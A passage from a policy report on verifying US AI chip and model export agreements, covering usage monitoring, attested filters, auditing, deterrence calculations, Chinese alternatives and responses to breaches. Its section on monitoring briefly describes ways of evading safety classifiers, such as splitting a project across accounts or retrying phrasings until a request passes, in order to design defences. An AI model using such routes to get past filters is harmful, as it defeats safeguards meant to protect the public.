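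The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) claims only that such methods can help researchers to study how models spread and to trace their outputs. An agreement could give the supplier the right to see the developer's training records if there is a match, and a derivative-model clause can require the developer to keep those records.

A rival developer could also learn techniques from people who worked with the original model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can pass on some of this know-how. Checking weights or answers would not reveal this. The supplier faces the same problem with nuclear advice under Part 810, and its best protection is to limit what local engineers see.

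### Monitoring requests for forbidden uses

Providers of hosted models already monitor for some forbidden uses. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run classifiers that check questions and answers in real time and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More powerful classifiers search for jailbreaks afterwards. The company aims to stop long exchanges that would take someone through the steps of making a weapon, rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

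The filters sometimes block legitimate questions, and Anthropic lets some users work without them. A partner's biodefence laboratory might reasonably ask for the same exemption. The supplier would then depend on the laboratory to supervise its own use of the model, even though dangerous questions are most likely there.

A filter also has access to the request but not its purpose, so it cannot distinguish a test of the ministry's own network from an attack on a neighbour's. Someone can split a project across several accounts or providers so that no one filter receives enough of it to flag as suspicious.

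### Keeping a partner's secrets

A provider has to read every question to find the forbidden ones, which gives a foreign ministry even more reason to object than logging does. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse expect states to object to any system that reports their chips' activity to outsiders, and prefer checks that run locally.

If the model runs in the partner's data centre, remote attestation makes it possible to check requests locally. The developer can include the filter in the approved software, and the chip's signed report confirms that the filter was loaded, without anyone reading the questions. The supplier might receive only a monthly count of blocked requests. This is probably the best technical answer to the conflict, though it has the same weaknesses as encrypted execution on present chips. The operator could also try thousands of phrasings until one got past the filter, so the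 software should lock an account after repeated blocks.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a more ambitious design that Ammann helped to develop. A secure processor would monitor the instructions going to and from each AI chip and block forbidden computations, and the chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. Several governments would have to agree to any change in the rules. The design is still a proposal, and it would work better for limiting training than for judging questions, because a processor can count operations much more easily than it can tell research on pesticides from research on nerve agents.

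In principle, cryptography could remove the conflict. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator could show that it had followed a rule without revealing anything else. But Rinberg and colleagues report that proofs for models the size of LLaMA-2, released in 2023, take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. At 1,000 seconds per token, proving a 400-token answer would take more than four and a half days.

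Until such methods improve, the two governments could let third-party auditors, perhaps from a neutral country, check the partner's requests to the model. Both governments would have to approve each auditor, but the partner could not change the auditors' reports. The auditors would work on the partner's premises and read the requests that the filter had flagged and a random sample of the rest. They would tell the supplier only the number and type of breaches they found. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on outside assessors for site security, but no known export agreement lets auditors read a foreign government's requests to a model.

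Random samples help much less here than with chips. If a ministry sends a million requests a year and the auditors read 500 at random without finding a problem, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.6 percent are forbidden, but that could still be almost 6,000 requests. A weapons project might need only 50. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing one of those, the auditors would have to read about 60,000 requests. Most of what they find will therefore come from the filter's flags, and a state that knows how to avoid the filter will probably avoid the auditors too.

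### Published weights

None of these checks works for a model whose weights the developer has published. There is no unauthorised copy to find, because anyone may have one. Users need no account, and no provider logs their queries. They can remove filters and distil the model on their own machines. A fingerprint might still show that a new model descends from the published one, but that is a breach only if a licence or agreement forbids it. The supplier's only chance to check is before publication, when it can test the model and decide whether to allow its release.

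For closed models, the answer differs from promise to promise, and often depends on where the model runs.

| Promise | Checkable now | Checkable with more work | Rests on trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has copied the weights | The site's security rating, and limits on outgoing data | Encrypted execution that withstands physical attack; trusted re-runs at a foreign site | That no copy left before the checks began or by a route they do not cover |
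| Only permitted people use the model | Which accounts use a hosted model, and whether resellers offer access | Tamper-evident logs in the partner's data centre | Who is at the keyboard |
| Nobody uses the answers to build a rival | Large campaigns against a hosted model, with unknown error rates | Fingerprints, backed by access to training records | Small campaigns, distillation inside the partner's data centre, and know-how |
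| Forbidden uses do not occur | Recognisable weapons questions to a hosted model | Attested filters and joint auditors, for models that serve governments | The purpose of ambiguous requests, and secret work by the state itself |

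## Winning agreement and responding to a breach

Inspections and logs give a supplier some chance of catching a partner that breaks its promises. Whether that is enough to deter the partner depends on what it would gain by cheating and what it would lose if caught.

### When keeping the promise pays

A partner that weighs only its own costs and benefits will keep its word when

chance of detection × loss from being cut off > gain from cheating

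Suppose a partner could gain 100 by secretly renting its chips to excluded companies. Inspectors have a 0.3 chance of finding out, and the partner would lose 500 if it were cut off. The expected loss is 0.3 × 500 = 150, so the partner is better off complying. If another supplier can replace 60 percent of what the partner would lose, the partner loses only 200 from a cut-off, and the expected loss falls to 60, which is less than the gain from cheating. With these numbers, the partner is better off cheating once another supplier can replace more than a third of the loss.

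The partner whose alternative is worth 60 percent as much as American supply would still sign the agreement, because American supply is worth 500 to it and the rival's offer only 300. Once it has signed, it would rather cheat than comply. A partner's eagerness to sign is therefore poor evidence that it will keep its promises.

To make compliance worthwhile again, the supplier could raise the chance of detection above 0.5, give the partner something else to lose, or reduce the gain from cheating. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, suggest terms that would reduce this gain. Chinese customers could rent exported chips for ordinary purposes, but not to train advanced models or do military or intelligence work. An operator that can legally serve most Chinese customers has less to gain by secretly serving the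 rest.

The loss from a cut-off also arrives slowly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool, because AI chips need replacing after three to five years. But if a partner had 100,000 chips of evenly spread ages and each lasted four years, it would lose only 25,000 in the first year. A partner that has just received a large order has the least to fear, so steady, smaller deliveries give the supplier more leverage than a few big ones.

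Malaysia shows how large the loss might be. The bank CIMB estimated that the November 2026 chip rule would lower growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points if it disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of the capacity under construction, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is about $1 billion in an economy of roughly $500 billion. Malaysia's exports to the United States are worth far more, at 233 billion ringgit (about $58 billion) in 2025. Lowyat.NET's *Anwar: Malaysia Won't Accept US Chip Curbs On Non-American Investments* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave that trade as a reason to cooperate. Most of what Malaysia could lose therefore has little to do with AI, which makes the American threat stronger but also harder to carry out over a minor breach, such as a few missing servers.

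The formula treats a country as a single decision-maker, but a smuggler keeps the profit while the whole country bears the penalty. A government that played no part in the smuggling still has to decide whether catching the smuggler is worth paying for more customs officers. The formula also works badly for governments that believe their survival is at stake. Pakistan kept enriching uranium through years of American pressure, and no realistic loss of chips would have outweighed what it thought it was gaining.

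### Chinese chips and cloud services

In September 2026 Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, said it could not meet demand even at home. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had no plan for a full international expansion and supplied only limited volumes to some countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports that Huawei had also raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 percent.

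The chips are also slower. The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is half the TPP of an H100 and less than a seventh that of a GB300. If the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary UAE terms were GB300s, Huawei would have to supply 3.75 million 950DTs a year to match them.

Huawei's 2027 training chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H200 from 2023, so Huawei lags by about four years on a single chip. Tom's Hardware puts the Huawei chip at half the H200's speed, but only because its H200 figure assumes that the H200 can skip some of the zeros in a calculation.

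A smaller buyer could still switch. Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a state AI project worth about $494 million, according to a 2026 Bloomberg report cited in The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Huawei was also competing to build a data centre for Egypt, and the Trump administration was preparing a counterbid. A rival offer can help a partner get better terms from Washington even if the rival has few chips to sell.

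Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba already rent out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, and they can offer it to a partner without American inspectors. But some Chinese companies' capacity abroad depends on American chips. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* describes a $2.5 billion data centre in Malaysia where ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The November 2026 rule targets such arrangements. If BIS enforces it, Chinese clouds will have to rely more on Huawei, which cannot make chips fast enough.

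### Open-weight models

Open models are a much better alternative than Chinese chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. The estimate used an index combining many benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. In a 2024 study, Epoch found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, and a lag of about 15 months in training computation.

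Both estimates predate the models of 2026. Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with the American leaders that summer, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

None of these measures shows how well an open model would do a ministry's own work. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and a small gap in test scores can accompany a large gap in performance on long, unsupervised jobs. On some tasks, such as those in Anthropic's June 2026 comparison with Kimi K2.7, there may be no gap.

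A partner also needs chips to run an open model. Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot AI, has at least two trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it fills the memory of about 14 Nvidia H200s or the same number of Huawei 950DTs. Huawei's chips are therefore a more realistic substitute for running a finished model than for training a new one. A partner that mainly wants chatbots for its ministries has less reason to accept American conditions than one that wants to train its own models.

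However, the supply of open models depends partly on chips that the United States controls. According to Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the White House said in autumn 2026 that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on GB300 servers in Thailand (Hindustan Times, *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). If chip conditions close that route, future open models may fall further behind, although nobody can withdraw the existing ones.

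### The conditions on Chinese technology

China began to set its own terms in October 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban exports of 6 and require a licence for the other 17. It had not been finalised by early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

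The restricted category would cover the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the developer used at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least two trillion parameters, or it ranks among the world's best. Meeting any one of these tests could trigger the control, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The United States used the same 10²⁶ figure in the AI Diffusion Rule.

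Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required Chinese companies to register before they export the listed technologies, which includes licensing the weights of a covered model to a foreign user. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state-media account cited in ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

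The draft would not control access through a website, an app or a programming interface. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but a company that owned the servers could get an automatic licence. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler procedures. Beijing, like Washington, would find it easiest to approve forms of access that it can later cut off.

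These duties fall on Chinese exporters. The published accounts of the draft mention no promise by a foreign government on retransfer, inspections or weapons. A partner can therefore get Chinese technology without making the commitments Washington might ask for, but it has no assurance of supply. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) warns that Indian businesses using DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models face uncertainty over future releases. Thorbecke's opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* argues that Beijing is making clear it can cut off supply, though it has not done so.

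### Strict conditions or wide export

The case for strict terms rests partly on timing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 memo that AI could transform military power within a few years. The Carnegie Endowment survey quotes his objection to putting such important infrastructure under the control of "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". People who share his forecast think even a brief delay for rivals matters a lot, and that the United States should keep its best technology among close allies while it is ahead.

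Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are willing to sell more chips but want Washington to bargain hard while it can. In May 2025, they judged exports of tens of thousands of chips over two or three years a manageable risk, but thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put Gulf companies on track to build the largest kind of data centre. They wanted legal guarantees from the host government, regular reports on chip locations, and limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI. They warned against trading chips for headline investment pledges, which often include projects already under way.

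The usual objection to strict terms is that they encourage customers to find or build another source. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries to grow. While Saudi Arabia faced limits on American chips, it expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu. The objection is weak for chips as long as Huawei cannot supply many foreign buyers. It is stronger for models, because a partner can download a capable Chinese one today.

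Supporters of wide export see AI as a contest for users. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues that the country with the largest "ecosystem" of developers and software will win. It compares AI to mobile phones, where a European standard beat a better American one because more companies adopted it. It also says that over 40 percent of African smartphone users have Chinese AI models by default because the largest phone company there installed them. But that figure is based on the number of phones with the models installed, and their owners may not use them.

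The institute supports some conditions, including location checks on exported chips and, for large data centres in the government's export programme, approved operators and know-your-customer checks. In 2026 it complained that companies had to go through a rigorous review to sell to the UAE but usually needed no licence to sell to Malaysia, where it saw a higher risk of diversion. It disagrees with the strict camp mainly over whether to refuse a sale when a partner's promises are imperfect.

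The best argument against wide export is that selling chips does not always spread American AI. The 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia earned Nvidia money, but ByteDance could use them to improve its own products. Exporting hosted models fits the ecosystem argument better, because the customer comes to depend on an American service.

Much of this disagreement stems from different forecasts of AI progress. The Carnegie Endowment survey found that people who expect sudden breakthroughs tend to favour control, while those who expect AI to spread gradually over decades tend to favour export. Someone unsure which forecast is right could sell hosted access widely, sell chips in instalments, and withhold the weights of the strongest models.

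### What partner governments object to

Southeast Asian governments have mostly agreed to comply with the American rules while refusing to take sides. Malaysia's second finance minister said "we will comply" nine days after Washington announced the November rule. A day earlier, The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia's China ties* (2026) had reported Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim as saying that Malaysia favoured neither Washington nor Beijing, though he generally found Beijing easier to deal with. He added that foreign investors who wanted help protecting their supply chains should pay for it.

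On 1 December Anwar accepted the American terms for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said he objected to restrictions that would stop Chinese and other companies from making semiconductors in Malaysia. The November rule restricts American chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies, not who can make semiconductors in Malaysia, so Malaysia can probably comply and still keep to Anwar's position. The difficult case will be a Chinese-owned data centre that wants Nvidia chips.

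Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them. He offered to facilitate American checks, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance*. He also objected to how people read the sales figures, because Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue but companies there used only 1 percent of the chips. Most shipments went straight to other countries. A supplier that relied on invoices would greatly overestimate how many chips its inspectors need to find in Singapore.

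In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule put some EU members, such as Germany, in the top tier and others, such as Poland, in the middle. European governments objected to the unequal treatment, and the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The rule would also have been awkward to apply inside the EU's single market, where German and Polish companies can normally trade freely.

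India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that governing AI also means making sure everyone has access to it. He said computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest in developing countries. A condition that caps a country's computing power conflicts with the aim of access for everyone, even if the country never intends to pass on a chip.

Gulf leaders have complained less in public, perhaps because they have obtained more. In 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that his company could not work with both the American and Chinese sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. G42 made this commercial choice under pressure, and by 2026 it had earned the company a place on the approved list. Saudi officials see HUMAIN's chips as a sovereign asset, so an American veto over how the company uses them is harder for them to accept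 than giving up Chinese hardware.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She notes that clubs of technologically advanced suppliers risk creating unequal tiers, an objection that Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement also faces. One study in her review discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

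A supplier can answer some of these objections in the text of an agreement. It can promise a partner terms as good as its neighbours get, publish the criteria for moving to a better tier, and let the partner's officials take part in inspections. These changes would make the bargain fairer, but the two sides would remain unequal, since only the supplier can stop the shipments. Partners may accept that inequality, as most non-nuclear states did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, if they get enough in return and trust the supplier to keep its promises.

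### The response to a suspected breach

The IAEA's statute sets out a sequence that an AI agreement could adapt. Inspectors report non-compliance, and the agency's board tells the state to correct it. If the state does not, the board can suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. An AI agreement needs more detail, because some of these steps work for chips but not for model weights.

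**Notice.** The supplier tells the partner in writing which promise it thinks somebody has broken and why. For chips, the notice might list the serial numbers of 200 chips that have stopped responding. From that day the operator should have to preserve its logs and leave the remaining chips where they are. With hosted access, the provider can block the suspicious account first and send the notice afterwards.

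The partner gets a fixed time to explain a possible breach, such as 14 days for missing chips and 24 hours for suspected theft of model weights. It should also say what it has done about the problem. If it has already arrested the smuggler, that is good evidence that it takes its promise seriously.

**Inspection.** If the explanation is not enough, inspectors visit the site. They should check that each chip returns a signed response instead of trusting its label. A US indictment describes smugglers using hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummy machines (News, *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access*, 2026). For model weights, inspectors can look for a security failure or an unusual transfer in the logs.

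In a partial suspension, the supplier stops deliveries or access only for the operator or ministry involved in the breach. This makes the penalty easier to justify and gives other operators in the country a reason to report violations. If a model is running abroad, the supplier can refuse to update it or, if it uses encrypted execution, let its decryption keys expire.

Under **full suspension**, the supplier stops everything the agreement covers. Hosted access ends within hours, which may hurt hospitals and schools that did nothing wrong. Suspension also stops future chip deliveries but does not disable chips already delivered. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no "kill switch" and should not have one, because hackers could use it too.

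A partner that breaches the agreement can ship its chips back or destroy them in front of an inspector. The agreement should say who pays for this, since the operator bought the chips. It is also worth demanding that the partner delete any model weights, even though nobody can verify that it has, because keeping them then becomes a clear breach.

| Step | Chips | Hosted access | Weights in the partner's country |
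| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice and explanation | Useful; most gaps have innocent causes | Useful, after blocking the account | Useful for finding the leak, usually too late to stop it |
| Inspection | Works well for location, less well for use | The provider's logs do most of the work | Can find a failure but cannot rule out copies |
| Partial suspension | Stops deliveries to one operator | Works at once | Works only if the supplier controls keys or updates |
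| Full suspension | Takes years to have its full effect | Works at once | Does not reach readable copies |
| Return or deletion | Possible, with the partner state's help | Nothing to return except collected answers and any model trained on them | Impossible to verify |

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, shows some of these steps in practice. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating possible false declarations about server purchases. That June, Singapore worked with the United States on an on-site check at the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries only in late November 2026, after an investigation of more than two years, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The diversion to China remains an allegation.

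Nvidia acted about seventeen months before the US government did, because refusing a customer requires less proof than publicly blacklisting one. The blacklisting mainly blocks future shipments. For chips already in Malaysia, the Malaysian government's response may matter more, since chips are of little use without electricity and a network connection. The government promised to tell data centres not to host, lease space to or provide services to the blacklisted companies.

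### Who decides that a breach occurred

Washington and Kuala Lumpur disagreed about basic facts in November 2026. The United States blacklisted three companies that it said were Malaysian, while Malaysia said only two were. Johari said customs checks had not yet established where the alleged re-exports took place. The disagreement does not prevent the United States from acting, because current American rules let it restrict its exports without Malaysia's consent.

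A supplier will not give up that power, because if a panel had to agree before the supplier could stop a shipment, a partner could delay the panel while the chips disappeared. Collective decisions can be slow, as Iran's case shows. An opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and it reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006.

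But a supplier that judges breaches alone can use an accusation to win an unrelated trade dispute. A workable compromise is to have a small technical panel establish the facts and let the supplier decide how to respond. The panel has one member from each government and a third whom both accept. The supplier may suspend deliveries immediately for a short period while the panel investigates, and within 30 days the panel reports on whether the chips are missing and who moved them. If the supplier's final decision does not fit those findings, it must explain why in writing.

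The panel should also decide whether the state broke its promise, failed to police a company, or did everything the agreement required and was deceived. A broken promise calls for a heavy penalty against the government, and poor policing calls for a deadline to improve enforcement. If the state was deceived, the supplier should punish only the company, or partners will learn to hide the smuggling they discover.

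Some evidence will come from spies or intercepted messages that the supplier does not want to reveal. The agreement can let one cleared official from the partner country read this evidence and tell the panel whether it supports the accusation. That official may side with their own government, but a supplier that shows its evidence to nobody will struggle to persuade third countries to join in a penalty.

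### Why suppliers forgive, and what it costs them

A supplier also loses something when it punishes a partner. The United States restored aid to Pakistan in 1981 because it needed help in Afghanistan, and it kept selling arms to allies that had passed American vehicles on to others. The UAE's support in the war with Iran would make it similarly hard for the United States to suspend the UAE. Companies that want to sell more chips will usually argue for leniency too.

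Partners can see this, so the compliance calculation should include the chance that the supplier will act. In the earlier example, the expected loss was 150. If the partner thinks there is only an even chance that Washington would impose a full cut-off, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 0.5 × 500 = 75, and cheating becomes worthwhile. A penalty of 350 that the supplier always imposes deters better because the expected loss is 0.3 × 350 = 105. A supplier should therefore prefer a suspension it is willing to carry out over a harsher threat it will probably drop.

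Washington's dealings with China also affect how seriously partners take its conditions. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. A Malaysian operator may wonder why it should turn away a Chinese customer that the United States would sell to directly, even if Washington replies that it reviewed these licences case by case and kept back the most powerful chips.

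China can also make enforcement harder by threatening to retaliate. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to the foreign subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China threatened controls on products made anywhere that contain Chinese rare earths, which chipmakers need, and the United States suspended its rule for a year. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry again hinted at retaliation after the November 2026 rule. A partner asked to exclude Chinese companies has to consider whether the United States will still insist on that after the next trade negotiation.

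Punishing partners that have done nothing wrong also weakens conditions. The June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's foreign users without accusing any foreign government of wrongdoing. The November rule reinterpreted older controls, so some data centre operators may have been in violation for years without knowing it. Morrison Foerster calls these claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

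A partner has less to lose by cheating if it thinks it could lose access even if it complies. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.2 chance of an arbitrary cut-off. Its probability of losing access is then 0.2 if it complies and 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44 if it cheats. Cheating therefore adds only 0.24 to the risk, and the expected loss from cheating falls from 150 to 120.

That is still enough to make compliance the better choice. But a partner that distrusts its supplier will also look for a substitute, for example by running some services on open models or buying a few Huawei clusters. If the substitute covers 20 percent of the loss from a cut-off, the expected loss from cheating becomes 0.24 × 400 = 96, slightly less than the gain of 100. Neither the distrust nor the substitute alone would have changed the result. A closed list of grounds for suspension, with notice and written reasons, somewhat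 limits the supplier's freedom, but it gives the partner less reason to prepare for a cut-off and more reason to avoid causing one.
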